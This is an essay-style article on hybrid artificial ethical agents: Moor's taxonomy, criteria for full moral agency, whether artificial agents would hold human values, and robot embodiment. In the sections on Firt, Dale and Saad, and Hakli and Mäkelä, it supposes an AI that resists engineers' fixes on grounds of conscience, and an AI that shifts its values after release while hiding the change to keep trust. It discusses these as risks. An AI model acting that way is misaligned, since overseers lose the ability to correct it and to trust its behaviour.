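# Hybrid artificial ethical agents: robot bodies, living tissue and uploaded minds

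## What counts as a full ethical agent, as artificial and as hybrid

In machine ethics, a full ethical agent can make moral judgments about a wide range of situations, give reasons for them, and answer for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example, and so far the only one philosophers widely accept. Laboratories have produced stranger candidates than the computer program, perhaps with a robot attached, that most people picture when they ask whether a machine could qualify. Human neurons growing on a chip have steered a robot dog, a simulation of a fruit fly's brain has driven a virtual body, and language models (programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text) have imitated particular people. Uploaded minds, which would run on computers as copies of individual brains, are further off, as are people whose brains surgeons would replace a piece at a time.

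Most of the vocabulary for these cases is older than the cases themselves. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) split the ethics of AI into two branches. The larger concerns how human developers should behave, and the smaller, machine ethics, concerns how robots and AI systems could themselves behave ethically. Researchers in machine ethics hope to build, or at least understand, what they call artificial moral agents, but they disagree about how much of a moral agent such a system should be.

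### Moor's four types

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, published the field's best-known classification of ethical agents in 2006 and restated it for general readers in 2009, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. The classification ranges from things that merely have moral effects to agents like humans.

An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's simplest example is a digital watch that helps its owner arrive at appointments on time.

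An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. For example, aircraft carry devices that warn pilots when the ground is too close. The designers did the moral reasoning, so the device can give its warning without any concept that crashing is bad.

An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out the ethically relevant information in many situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. In Moor's phrase, such an agent acts from ethics, while the cockpit alarm only acts according to ethics.

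A *full ethical agent* makes judgments about many situations and can often justify them. It also has the "central metaphysical features" that we usually attribute to ourselves. Moor lists consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have mental states that are about something). Moor's example is a normal adult human.

The boundaries between these types are looser than the list suggests. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), which gives an earlier version of the list, allows that one agent can belong to several types at once and that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only by degree. An explicit agent need only "act as if it had" general principles. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) places most current AI among the implicit agents, attributing its good behaviour to hard-coded safety limits. That seems right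 for a content filter, but it fits a modern language model badly, since the model will weigh competing principles on request and defend a conclusion. By Moor's "as if" wording, such a model already looks like an explicit agent.

An explicit ethical agent may argue well about morality, but that doesn't settle whether it is conscious or free, as a full agent would be. This didn't much trouble Moor, since a chess program plays well without consciousness and perhaps a robot could do ethics well without it too. He advised researchers to aim for explicit agents and leave full ones to speculation. But most of the interesting questions about living tissue and copied minds are in that speculative part.

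### What the full type requires

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that one could doubt whether an autopilot, which is near the bottom of his scheme, is an agent at all. They take their definition from the philosopher Kenneth Himma.

Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* defines an agent as something capable of acts, which come from intentional mental states. People and dogs qualify, but trees do not, because growing leaves is not an act in this sense. A moral agent is an agent that is also accountable for its behaviour, and Himma considers two capacities necessary and jointly sufficient for that.

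The first capacity is free choice, which requires at least that the agent be the direct cause of what it does. If A injects B with a drug that makes B uncontrollably angry, B has not freely chosen the outburst. The second is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down further:

- the agent has concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible";
- it grasps basic principles, for instance that one should not intentionally harm people without some justification;
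- it can tell which facts make a principle relevant;
- it applies the principle correctly in the obvious cases.

Himma argues that this list presupposes consciousness, though it doesn't mention it. In his view, praise and punishment are rational responses only to a being that can feel things like pride and shame, so accountability makes no sense for anything else.

Erez Firt, another philosopher who writes on machine ethics, holds that a full ethical agent needs autonomy, moral understanding, and a certain level of consciousness. An agent with enough consciousness would have mental states that are about things, feel compassion and other moral emotions, be able to praise or condemn what others do, and have a conscience about its own conduct. Firt also argues that an artificial agent that meets all these criteria need not have a *human* morality. The checklist is convenient for unusual agents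 because they may meet some criteria but not others. For example, a program might understand moral questions well without feeling anything, while a lump of brain tissue might conceivably have feelings but no understanding.

Not everyone accepts the last item. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team that can give a robot any sophisticated capacity except consciousness, and argues that the team could still build a moral agent. Semler means phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, such as the way pain hurts. Semler grants that a moral agent needs *access* consciousness, which means only that information in one part of the mind is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning.

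The argument is that moral agency seems to need four capacities (action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding) and that none of them requires feeling. On the standard theory of action, an intentional action is one that beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way. Believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything in particular, and someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard may feel no pang of desire. If ordinary beliefs and desires can cause actions without being felt, a robot with unfelt beliefs and desires could act intentionally.

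This is a decent reply to Himma, whose argument from shame shows at most that punishing an unfeeling thing would be pointless, and not obviously that the thing could not act for moral reasons. Pain is a harder test for Semler, who counts it among the concepts that moral reasoning draws on. Reasonable people disagree about whether something that has never been hurt can understand what is wrong with hurting people, and giving it a body or a few hundred thousand neurons will not settle the question.

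How much the neurons matter depends on a larger dispute about minds. *Functionalism* is the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together, not on what they are made of. *Biological naturalism* is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things that a computer program lacks. Its best-known defender, John Searle, held that intentional states "are realized in the neurophysiology of the brain" (quoted in an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute). A functionalist would therefore learn very little about an agent's moral standing from the fact that it runs on neurons, whereas a biological naturalist would conclude that it meets a requirement for consciousness that no ordinary computer meets.

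Philosophers are similarly divided over agency in general, apart from moral agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a permissive camp that looks for interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and a strict camp, the enactivists, that ties agency to the organization of living systems. For enactivists, an agent must mark off its own boundary without an observer defining it, have norms that follow from its own conditions of survival, and actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros, whose work Fourie cites, applied these conditions to current language models and concluded that the models are not agents.

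Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) reach the same conclusion about present AI by a different argument. They distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency, and hold that current systems lack genuine agency because they work within fixed objectives and cannot authentically shape their dealings with the world. They leave open whether future systems could have it. Both objections suggest the experiment of giving a system a body, a metabolism or something to lose.

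### Agents and patients

A moral agent can do right or wrong, while a moral patient can be wronged. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, says that agents have responsibilities, while patients have rights because harm to them matters. Simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices are patients only. For example, tormenting a cat is wrong because it harms the cat, but people do not blame a cat for hurting mice.

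Müller adds that philosophers normally assume every agent is also a patient. This assumption may be wrong. If Semler is right, an agent could be answerable for its conduct without having any experiences. On the common view that only a conscious being can be a patient, such an agent would not be one, so nobody could wrong it.

Living tissue raises the opposite worry, that something could be a moral patient while being nowhere near a moral agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes a formal test for "minimal agency", a simple kind that comes before anything like conscious thought, and cautions that having it does not necessarily confer moral status. The paper lists brain organoids with bodies among the hard cases. An organoid is a small three-dimensional tissue, grown from stem cells, that resembles part of an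 organ. The usual outward signs of intention are hard to apply to an organoid, so an observer could badly overestimate or underestimate its agency.

### Artificial does not mean silicon

Himma classifies agents as natural or artificial by their origin. Natural agents exist because of biological processes, above all reproduction. Artificial agents are things that intentional agents manufacture "out of pre-existing materials that are external to the manufacturers". Those materials could be silicon, steel or skin cells, so an artificial agent can also be biological.

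Something can be both artificial and biological. Tolmeijer and colleagues give Himma's example of a clone of a living being, which is as biological as any other animal but was deliberately made. A robot built from living cells would be artificial in the same way. Without the requirement that the materials be external to the makers, parents might count as manufacturers of their children.

The definition becomes harder to apply as the human contribution grows. An uploaded mind would still count as artificial, because engineers would have made the program and the computer, even if every memory in it came from a person who was born in the usual way. Someone who receives artificial brain parts one by one is harder to classify. Himma's test concerns how an agent comes into existence, and it is not obvious how to apply it to a person who existed before any manufacturing began and whose materials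 then changed.

### What makes an artificial agent hybrid

A hybrid agent is an artificial agent that has at least one of a body, a living part and a copied human mind, either alongside ordinary software or in place of it. A software-only agent has none of these and runs on ordinary computers.

One is a body, through which the agent senses, acts and can come to harm. Müller distinguishes robots from software by their sensors and actuators, the parts that detect and act on the world. By that standard, self-driving cars are robots, and humanoid machines are a tiny minority of robots. Much of machine ethics ignores this distinction. Moor counts both software and hardware agents as "robots", and Tolmeijer and colleagues use "machine" for both. The body may also be simulated, as long as the agent can sense, act and come to harm through it inside the simulation.

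Another is living tissue. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) observe in *Playing Brains* that debate about mixing human and artificial intelligence has concentrated on putting AI into human brains, through implants that link brain and computer. They discuss the reverse case, DishBrain, an experiment that put a working network of human neurons into a computing environment.

The third is a human-originated feature, meaning a part or property that comes from humans, such as cells, the structure of a brain, or a record of one person's views. This category is somewhat arbitrary, because every large language model learns from human writing, and one could say that its whole mind, if it has one, is of human origin. But such a model learns from the writing of a great many people and reproduces none of them in particular. A model fitted to one person is different enough to deserve the separate label.

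The three additions are independent. A warehouse robot has only a body. A language model that imitates someone's grandmother has only the human-originated feature. A robot dog steered by human neurons has all three, since it has a body and the neurons are both living and human.

"Hybrid" has other meanings in machine ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues use it for systems that combine top-down rules with learning, and Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, uses it for a rule-based program that governs a language model. It can also suggest groups of people and machines acting together. Brey (2014) analyses such networks without treating the artifacts in them as moral agents.

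The table classifies the main cases. An agent's substrate is the material that carries out its processing, and a connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections.

| Case | Substrate | Body | Origin of the mind | Origin of the goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only agent | Silicon | None | Training on many people's writing | Developers and users |
| AI in a robot | Silicon | Physical | Training | Developers and users; perhaps the robot's own upkeep |
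| Robot made of living cells | Living cells | Physical | No known mind | The cells' natural behaviour and the designers' plan |
| Rat with human brain tissue | Rat and human neurons | Physical | A rat's brain with human tissue added | The rat |
| Human neurons steering a robot | Human neurons and silicon | Physical | A new network, copied from nobody | Experimenters |
| Language model of one person | Silicon | None | Training, plus a record of that person's views | Developers, and the person as recorded |
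| Simulated fruit fly | Silicon | Simulated | A fly's connectome | The fly's evolved wiring and the experimenters |
| Uploaded human | Silicon | Simulated, robotic or none | One person's brain | That person, and anyone who edits the copy |
| Person with a gradually replaced brain | Neurons giving way to artificial parts | The person's own | The person | The person |

The last two columns often don't match. Neurons on a chip may all be human and still work towards a target that an experimenter picked. An uploaded mind would want whatever its original wanted, even though it would have no human cells. The goals column is therefore probably a better guide to whether an agent has human values than the presence of human material.

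### Four questions for every case

1. Is the agent artificial?
2. Does it meet the conditions for full ethical agency?
3. Would its morality resemble human morality?
4. Who answers for its acts?

Himma's test is enough to answer the first question in most cases. Answering the second requires Firt's three marks and a view on whether Semler is right to drop felt consciousness as a requirement. It also requires evidence that is hard to get. Moor proposed judging a robot's ethical competence mainly by the justifications it offers, but Brophy warns that a language model often constructs its explanation after the decision, so the stated reasons may have little to do with how it decided. Good justifications are therefore evidence of competence but rather weak evidence of any inner states beyond that.

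Question three is separate from question two because an agent could be conscious, free and thoughtful and still hold values that people find repellent. Human communities disagree about morality, so there is no single human code for the agent's values to match. The sensible standard is whether they fall somewhere within the human range.

The fourth question, about blame, has several possible answers. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, writing in the collection by Poulsen and colleagues, want the humans who design and build a machine to be blamed for its unethical behaviour, and they are glad that ethical machines are not full agents. Moor suggests fixing a robot that is less than a full agent, because it can cause harm without deserving punishment. Müller notes that responsibility for a car is already shared among the maker, the driver, the mechanic and the authorities who maintain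 the road. Czyszczoń discusses the more worrying possibility of a "responsibility gap", in which a system that keeps learning behaves unpredictably and it is hard to find anyone who is properly to blame.

Legislators can settle an agent's legal status before philosophers agree on its moral status. Fourie separates legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions, from moral agency. A corporation can make contracts and be sued in its own name, and courts need not first decide whether it has a conscience. Legislators could treat some hybrid agents in the same way. They would have more people to consider than with ordinary software, because a hybrid agent may also involve a donor who gave the cells, or a person whose brain or writings were copied.

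## An agent made only of software

A software-only agent is plainly artificial by Himma's test. It is much less clear whether such an agent could be a full ethical agent, and if so, whether its morality would resemble human morality.

Today's systems probably don't qualify as moral agents. Semler argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) that strictly speaking they are not agents of any kind, because they lack the beliefs and desires that intentional action requires. Some philosophers think a system has beliefs if its behaviour follows the patterns that beliefs would produce, while others think it needs the right sort of internal representations. Semler holds that language models lack beliefs on both views, as do reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. On the behavioural view, this conclusion may not hold for future models, because more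 coherent behaviour would give them a better claim to beliefs.

Semler also distinguishes two senses of "moral agent". A *deontic* moral agent can act wrongly, and a *responsible* moral agent can also deserve blame for it. Only a responsible agent is a full moral agent. A program that was merely a deontic agent could do wrong without deserving blame, which is one way a responsibility gap could open.

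### Firt's argument for a different morality

Suppose engineers do eventually build a full agent, and suppose they train it on human values. One might expect it to end up with a human morality. Firt (2024), in *What makes full artificial agents morally different*, argues that it might not. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A full artificial agent meets Firt's criteria of autonomy, moral understanding and consciousness.
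2. Its makers train it to align with human values.
3. Human morality depends on more than these capacities and this training.
4. So the capacities and the training do not guarantee a human morality.
5. An agent that thinks a human value is mistaken may not be inclined to honour it.

The third step needs more detail. The obvious sources of human morality are evolution, the structure of the human brain, emotion and culture. *free agents*, a discussion on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, attributes the similarities between human moralities to shared evolutionary biases, such as a tendency to empathise, and to ways of reasoning that people learn from dealing with the world. It attributes many of the differences to culture and education.

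A program did not evolve by natural selection and had no childhood. Its processing may have little in common with a human brain's. Firt's full agent has emotions, but they need not have the same triggers as human ones. It might feel compassion for insects and nothing when someone desecrates a grave.

Firt's claim is that the artificial agent's values would differ from those of human communities in general, however much those communities disagree among themselves.

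The claim that the agent's values would be different is much stronger than step four, that training doesn't guarantee a human morality. Step four is easy to accept, because very little guarantees anything about a complicated mind, and parents can't guarantee their children's values either. The stronger claim requires the different causes to produce a different result, and the list above doesn't show that they do.

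The practical trouble lies in the fifth step. A company might train an agent to respect the customs of its customers, most of whom eat meat, and the agent might come to believe that farming animals is a grave wrong. In an ordinary program, engineers would treat this as a bug to fix, but a full agent would have a conscience and, from its own point of view, a moral reason to resist the fix. On Firt's account, feelings could therefore make an agent with unusual values harder to direct, although people sometimes hope that feelings would make machines safer.

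### From different causes to different values

Different causes often have the same effect. A child in Lagos and a child in Oslo learn from different teachers that seven is a prime number, and a computer can establish this by a method neither child uses. If morality resembled arithmetic in this way, an agent's history would matter very little, because any good enough reasoner would reach the same answers.

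*Evolutionary debunking arguments* challenge that comparison. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain them with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have good reason to hold it, because the process that produced it had nothing to do with where baobabs grow.

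In a debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. The argument is that selection did much to shape human values but does not track moral truth, so those values lack justification. In Sharon Street's version, as Dale and Saad report it, there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped anyone reproduce. Parents who put their own children first would have left more descendants whether or not doing so is right.

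Some debunkers target all of morality, while others target only parts of it, such as egoistic values, the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. The narrower arguments are generally more plausible. When an argument threatens a very large share of someone's beliefs, it can be reasonable to reject the argument rather than the beliefs.

How this applies to an artificial agent depends on what moral facts are. Suppose first that they hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. If the debunkers are right, human values may be badly mistaken, in which case a machine that somehow reasoned its way to the moral truth would disagree with humans. If the debunkers are wrong, and humans are fairly good at detecting moral truth, a capable machine could end up agreeing with them despite its different history.

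Street prefers constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a suitable procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. On this view, a different course of evolution would have produced different attitudes, and so different moral facts. Dale and Saad draw a comparison with etiquette, where nobody worries that evolution has misled us, because our attitudes settle what counts as polite. A constructivist could therefore accept that an artificial agent had a different morality without having to call either side mistaken.

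But even a constructivist can lose a value by learning where it came from. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose the right procedure is to reflect fully, knowing all the facts, and that the belief would not survive this because of certain facts about evolution. Evidence for those facts is then evidence against the belief by the person's own standards.

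So Firt's stronger claim is true on some respectable views but not on others. But Street's argument about other courses of evolution concerns creatures whose attitudes arose independently of ours, as an intelligent octopus's would have. A language model's values have a different cause from human values, but that cause is largely human beings. The values can therefore still be the same, just as a photocopy has the same words as the handwritten letter it was made from.

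### Learning morality from human writing

One commenter in the *free agents* discussion replies in passing that an agent that had to work out ethics without being human would be less informed than a human philosopher, though more objective. The commenter makes an exception for an agent built on a language model, which would have some indirect access to human moral intuitions.

This seems right, and it weakens the third step of Firt's argument considerably. Culture is no longer missing, because the model learns from novels, court judgments, sermons and internet arguments. Evolution also influences the model indirectly, because people wrote down the reactions that natural selection gave them. A model can therefore learn that betraying a friend is worse than betraying a stranger without having evolved from creatures that needed friends. But if it has no experiences, it can't get the feeling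 that goes with the judgment from text.

Davenport, a researcher at Bilkent University, offers a different reason to doubt that biology matters so much. Davenport holds that moral behaviour is concerned only with social well-being, whatever the individuals in the society are made of. Biology is the root of the human concept of morals and clearly affects how humans reason about it, but Davenport sees no basis for thinking that it will restrict the development of artificial moral agents. This is a persuasive argument that such agents are possible, but it is less reassuring about whether they would share human values, because a group of programs could have its own social life, and what is good for that group might be bad for people.

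Some evidence suggests that people recognise a model's moral reasoning as good. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* compared moral evaluations written by humans with ones written by GPT-4, a now outdated OpenAI model. A representative sample of 299 US adults rated the evaluations without knowing their source. They rated the model's reasoning as better than the humans' on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness.

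This is a striking result for a model of that age, and a system with a thoroughly alien morality would probably not have produced it by accident. But the participants were rating quality, not whether they agreed with a verdict. I can admire a judge's reasoning and still think the defendant should have gone free. The sample was also American, so it can't show whether people elsewhere would have been equally impressed. An agent with strange values could also be rated highly if it could predict what its audience liked to read.

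Firt's stronger claim could be true even if models inherit nearly everything from people. A model learns from communities that disagree about family, religion, punishment and animals, and its developers then adjust the result. No community may ever have held the resulting mixture of values. Each value would be recognisably human, but the agent's ranking of them might not be.

### Whether inherited values would last

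An AI that inherits human values also may not keep them. Dale and Saad worry mainly about an AI that starts with good values and then encounters a debunking argument.

If its developers never exposed the agent to such arguments in training, it could behave well throughout training and change its values after release, when it first encountered one. It might also have a reason to hide the change, since it could pursue its new values only if people kept trusting it.

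Withholding the arguments is not a promising solution. Their premises appear throughout any large body of text, mixed in with ordinary biology and standards of evidence, so removing them could damage the system's reasoning about other things. A capable system with internet access would probably find them anyway. Dale and Saad add that the system might notice that someone had suppressed information about debunking arguments, infer that nobody would do so unless the arguments called for a change of values, and change its values for that reason.

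The alternative is to teach the system which debunking arguments to accept, but it might apply the lesson too broadly. For example, if it correctly gives up a bias against other species because the bias comes from human tribalism, it might also discard everything else that comes from tribalism, possibly including the good belief that friends and family matter.

A system that cares about the origins of values can also examine the origins of its own. It will know that humans helped choose them, that humans are products of natural selection, and that humans often influence one another's values in ways that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad point out that training people to pursue a goal sometimes backfires in families, politics and religion. This often happens because the trainee decides that they know better than the trainer or that the trainer influenced them unduly, and an AI could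 come to believe both.

Copying human behaviour doesn't avoid the problem, because humans have no settled response to copy. The experts disagree, and they often give vague judgments of plausibility with no clear advice about what to do.

I put less weight on this danger than Dale and Saad do, at least for language models. A philosopher can find Street's argument convincing and still put their own children first. Human writing contains many examples of this inconsistency as well as the arguments, and a model that learns from it may pick up both. Still, nobody should want to rely on a machine being inconsistent in this way.

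Dale and Saad think that a system should err on the side of changing too little. Small moral mistakes can be corrected later, whereas a powerful AI with the wrong new values might leave nobody able to correct it. They therefore propose a parliament of AIs with deliberately different outlooks, which can act only when its members largely agree. Their toy example uses three copies of GPT-4, fine-tuned (trained further) to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The utilitarian judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, and the deontologist believes in duties that good consequences can't simply override. The members are shown fabricated evidence that humans believe premature death is bad merely because of evolution. They then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical.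 If the rule is consensus, the parliament passes the test as long as one member votes against the killing.

The proposal relies on inaction being safe, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that it often isn't, for instance on a motorway. It also shifts the question from the morality of each member to the behaviour of the parliament as a whole, which might be acceptable even if no member had a morality that people would want to live under.

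### Values that someone else installed

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, philosophers at the University of Helsinki, think an artificial agent that does something terrible because of its values isn't responsible at all, since someone else gave it those values. They write about robots, but their argument doesn't depend on the robot having a body, so it applies equally to software.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä begin with a weakness in the usual debate. A critic says that robots lack some capacity that moral responsibility requires, and a roboticist promises to build it into the next generation. To avoid this, Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a robot that is already conscious, has emotions, understands the consequences of its actions and can reflect critically on its values. They argue that it may still not be responsible, because of how it came to be that way.

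The argument rests on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase any that compete with it. Neither woman knows about this. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is just as happy about it, and when she reflects on her new values she fully endorses them.

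Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, even though the two are now psychologically alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, autonomy depends on an agent's history as well as its present state. Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineering a robot's values is more like what the dean did than like the way people normally acquire their values.

Unlike Beth, a new robot has no values of its own to lose. Mele also describes a case like this, in which a devil creates an agent with its values already in place. The devil overrides nothing, yet Mele still counts some of those values as compelled. He uses "shed" to mean get rid of a value or greatly weaken it. A value is compelled if the agent's own psychology prevents it from deliberately creating conditions that would let it shed the value, and if the agent did not arrange this for itself.

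Modern systems' ability to learn doesn't help either. A learning robot must start with an objective, such as a reward to maximise, or it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that other agents give the robot this objective, that it guides everything the robot learns later, and that the robot can't shed it. Their argument fits a simple reinforcement learner quite well, but it is harder to say which value a language model couldn't shed. Developers first train the model to predict text and then reward answers they like, but the finished model doesn't necessarily want to predict text or collect rewards.

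The standard objection is that humans are in the same position. Nobody chooses their genes or parents, and a five-year-old has little say in the values taught at home. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that outside factors may determine people's characters completely, but they reply that the *kind* of determination matters. An ordinary upbringing leaves people able to revise what they were taught. They describe a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy after a few years of bloodshed and ends up a peace activist. They doubt that one could even imagine the same story about a robot.

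I think this reply is weaker than it looks, partly because Hakli and Mäkelä themselves note that, on Mele's account, the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. Evolution could therefore be a source. Most people can't shed their aversion to agony or their love for their children, and they did not arrange to have either. So either a few compelled values are enough to destroy responsibility, and humans aren't responsible, or humans can be responsible despite having a few, and perhaps so can a machine that is able to revise most of its other values.

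The story about the mercenary is now easier to imagine with a machine in his place, and it is close to what Dale and Saad fear. In their scenario, an AI learns where its values came from, decides that its makers had no special insight, and gives up some of those values. By Mele's test, values that the AI could shed in this way would not be compelled. Developers who want a safe machine have good reason to prevent the freedom that would make it responsible, but the more firmly they fix its values, the stronger the case for blaming them instead of the machine.

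Blaming the developers is also difficult. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, observe that responsibility traditionally requires control and knowledge, and that people who hand decisions to learning systems give up some of both. The resulting responsibility gap may remain even if one tries to blame a group instead of an individual.

Some philosophers try to fill this gap by treating people and machines as a collective agent, in which the machine carries part of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä reject this, arguing that if a robot can't be a moral agent, it can't be partially responsible either. That leaves the gap open when nobody could have known what would happen. It doesn't excuse people who release a system knowing they can't predict it, because they chose to release it.

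### Which jobs need an agent that feels

An agent could have no feelings even if the argument from installed values did not apply to it. Like Semler, Formosa and colleagues think a future system that combines different approaches to ethical decision-making could have at least a limited kind of moral agency without consciousness.

Critics of this idea often say that moral understanding depends on emotion. Semler discusses an argument by the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, who compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind person with a device that identifies the colour of whatever they touch. Rodogno says the blind person can use colour words correctly most of the time but can't grasp why some colours strike people as calming. Semler replies that the blind person still has the concept of red, and can learn both that blue calms people and why it does.

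Empathy raises a similar question. Psychopaths tend to be good at working out what others feel but poor at feeling it with them. On one account that Semler cites, the reverse is true of autistic people. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola concludes that moral agency needs shared feeling. Semler answers that psychopaths may simply be *bad* moral agents, who understand what is wrong but lack the motivation to avoid it. That seems possible, but an unfeeling machine would then need another source of motivation.

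Suppose, though, that it works, and that unfeeling moral agents exist. Semler uses the name Indifference for the view that they should be eligible for any job that a human moral agent can do. The argument for it is that if two human doctors are equally competent, nobody should care which one makes a decision, so insisting on a human over an equally competent machine can look like prejudice in favour of one's own species.

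Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, rejects Indifference, and the thesis gives two cases. In the first, a mechanic must decide whether to move Mel up the queue because her car has broken down and she is hurrying home to her sick cat. It doesn't seem to matter whether the mechanic is human, so long as it weighs Mel's claim fairly against those of the other customers. In the second, a military commander must decide whether to send a soldier named Eleanor on a mission that might kill her. Many people feel that a human should make this decision, even if a machine would consider all the same facts.

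Semler explains the difference with two asymmetries. The *moral status asymmetry* is that human moral agents are also moral patients, while, on the common view that Semler adopts, unfeeling agents are not. The machine would have no interests to weigh against Eleanor's, so it would have to sacrifice itself to spare a human even a minor rights violation, unless other people's interests were at stake. Refusing the machine the job would not wrong it either.

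The *affective asymmetry* is that humans feel their emotions, whereas the machine has at most the parts of emotion that involve thinking and behaviour. It could recognise that Eleanor was frightened and give her fear proper weight. After her death it could admit a mistake and change its policy, but it could not feel guilt or regret, which are a large part of how people hold one another responsible.

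Both asymmetries limit the relationships that people can have with such an agent. A relationship in which only one side has rights is unequal. Semler compares it to the relationship between an adult and a child, which differs from one between two adults because the adult may confiscate the child's phone but the child may not confiscate the adult's. Friendship and romance also require feelings on both sides. If Bert acts lovingly towards Ernie but feels nothing, Ernie is mistaken about what kind of relationship they have.

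Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher, has objected that people can judge even each other only by appearances, so a machine that behaved lovingly enough should count. Semler answers that we can rely on appearances with other humans because we already know that humans can feel, whereas we know that the machine in the imagined case cannot.

I find the argument about friendship more convincing than the one about the commander. To isolate the moral point, Semler assumes that the human and artificial commanders are equally competent. That is fair in a thought experiment, but real alternatives are rarely so evenly matched. If an artificial commander brought noticeably more soldiers home, Eleanor might well prefer it to a human who would grieve for her. The asymmetries are a reason to want a human in the role, but greater competence could outweigh it.

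They also do not apply to every artificial agent. Firt's full agent is conscious and has moral emotions, so it could regret Eleanor's death and could itself be wronged, though it might not share her values. Semler's agent could share all her values but would regret nothing, because it has no feelings. Many philosophers doubt that software alone could produce a conscious agent, and some of them think that feeling requires a living body.

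## An artificial mind in a robot body

A robot's body can move things, hurt people and break, though it is not alive. Most engineers who put AI in robots take a model much like the ones behind chatbots and connect it to cameras and motors. The resulting robot has no particular stake in its own condition. A few researchers have instead started with simple agents that must keep themselves fed, hoping that an agent with needs of its own could come to care about the needs of others.

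### From camera image to motor command

Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, divides the work between two models. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes in images and video, plans the task and talks to people. A vision-language-action model turns images and words into movement. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), someone asks a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The process is roughly this:

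1. The planning model receives the request and the camera images, and breaks the task into steps, such as walking to the table and picking up the can.
2. The action model takes the current step and the latest images and produces a short run of motor commands, which roboticists call an action chunk.
3. The robot moves, the cameras supply new images, and the action model produces another chunk.
4. The planning model keeps track of progress, and either goes on to the next step or retries one that failed.

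*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the inner loop of a similar system in more detail. The robot carries out only the beginning of each chunk of commands before it takes new images, so between images it acts on slightly old information. If monitoring detects something abnormal, the system holds back the remaining commands until a reasoning model has reviewed the evidence.

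*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), which covers an earlier version of Google's system, describes several layers of protection, from reasoning about what an action means to simple collision avoidance. The layers catch different mistakes. A collision system can stop an arm before it hits a child, but working out that the arm shouldn't hand the child a hot cup of coffee requires a model with knowledge of children and coffee. Any moral judgment the robot has is therefore mostly in the planning model, which is ordinary software.

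Still, having a body changes the consequences of a mistake. Someone who gets a dangerous recipe from a chatbot usually has time to read it and decide against cooking it, but a robot that cooks the recipe itself may start a fire before anyone can intervene. The difference is partly one of degree, since software can send money or delete records, which can also be hard to undo. But injuries are often permanent, and a robot can injure people who never asked it for anything.

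An agent with a body can also reach the right moral conclusion and still do the wrong thing, because it reached it too late or misjudged what it had already done. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report how well the planning model finds an important moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3% for accuracy, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Nobody would notice a second's delay in a written conversation, but it is long enough to overfill a cup or trap someone's fingers. The model was worse at judging how far a task had got, and put it in the correct fifth only 57.4% of the time.

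### Tests of physical safety judgment

Asimov's fictional robots obey laws written in English, which for a long time made the laws useless to engineers. When someone asked roboticists in 2009 about building them in, the reply was "how the heck do you program that?" Language models removed this obstacle because they can take rules in ordinary English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and introduces a way to generate "constitutions", or written rules of conduct, for robots. It also introduces ASIMOV, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for judgments about physical safety, and shows that automatically amending a constitution can bring a model's answers closer to the benchmark's.

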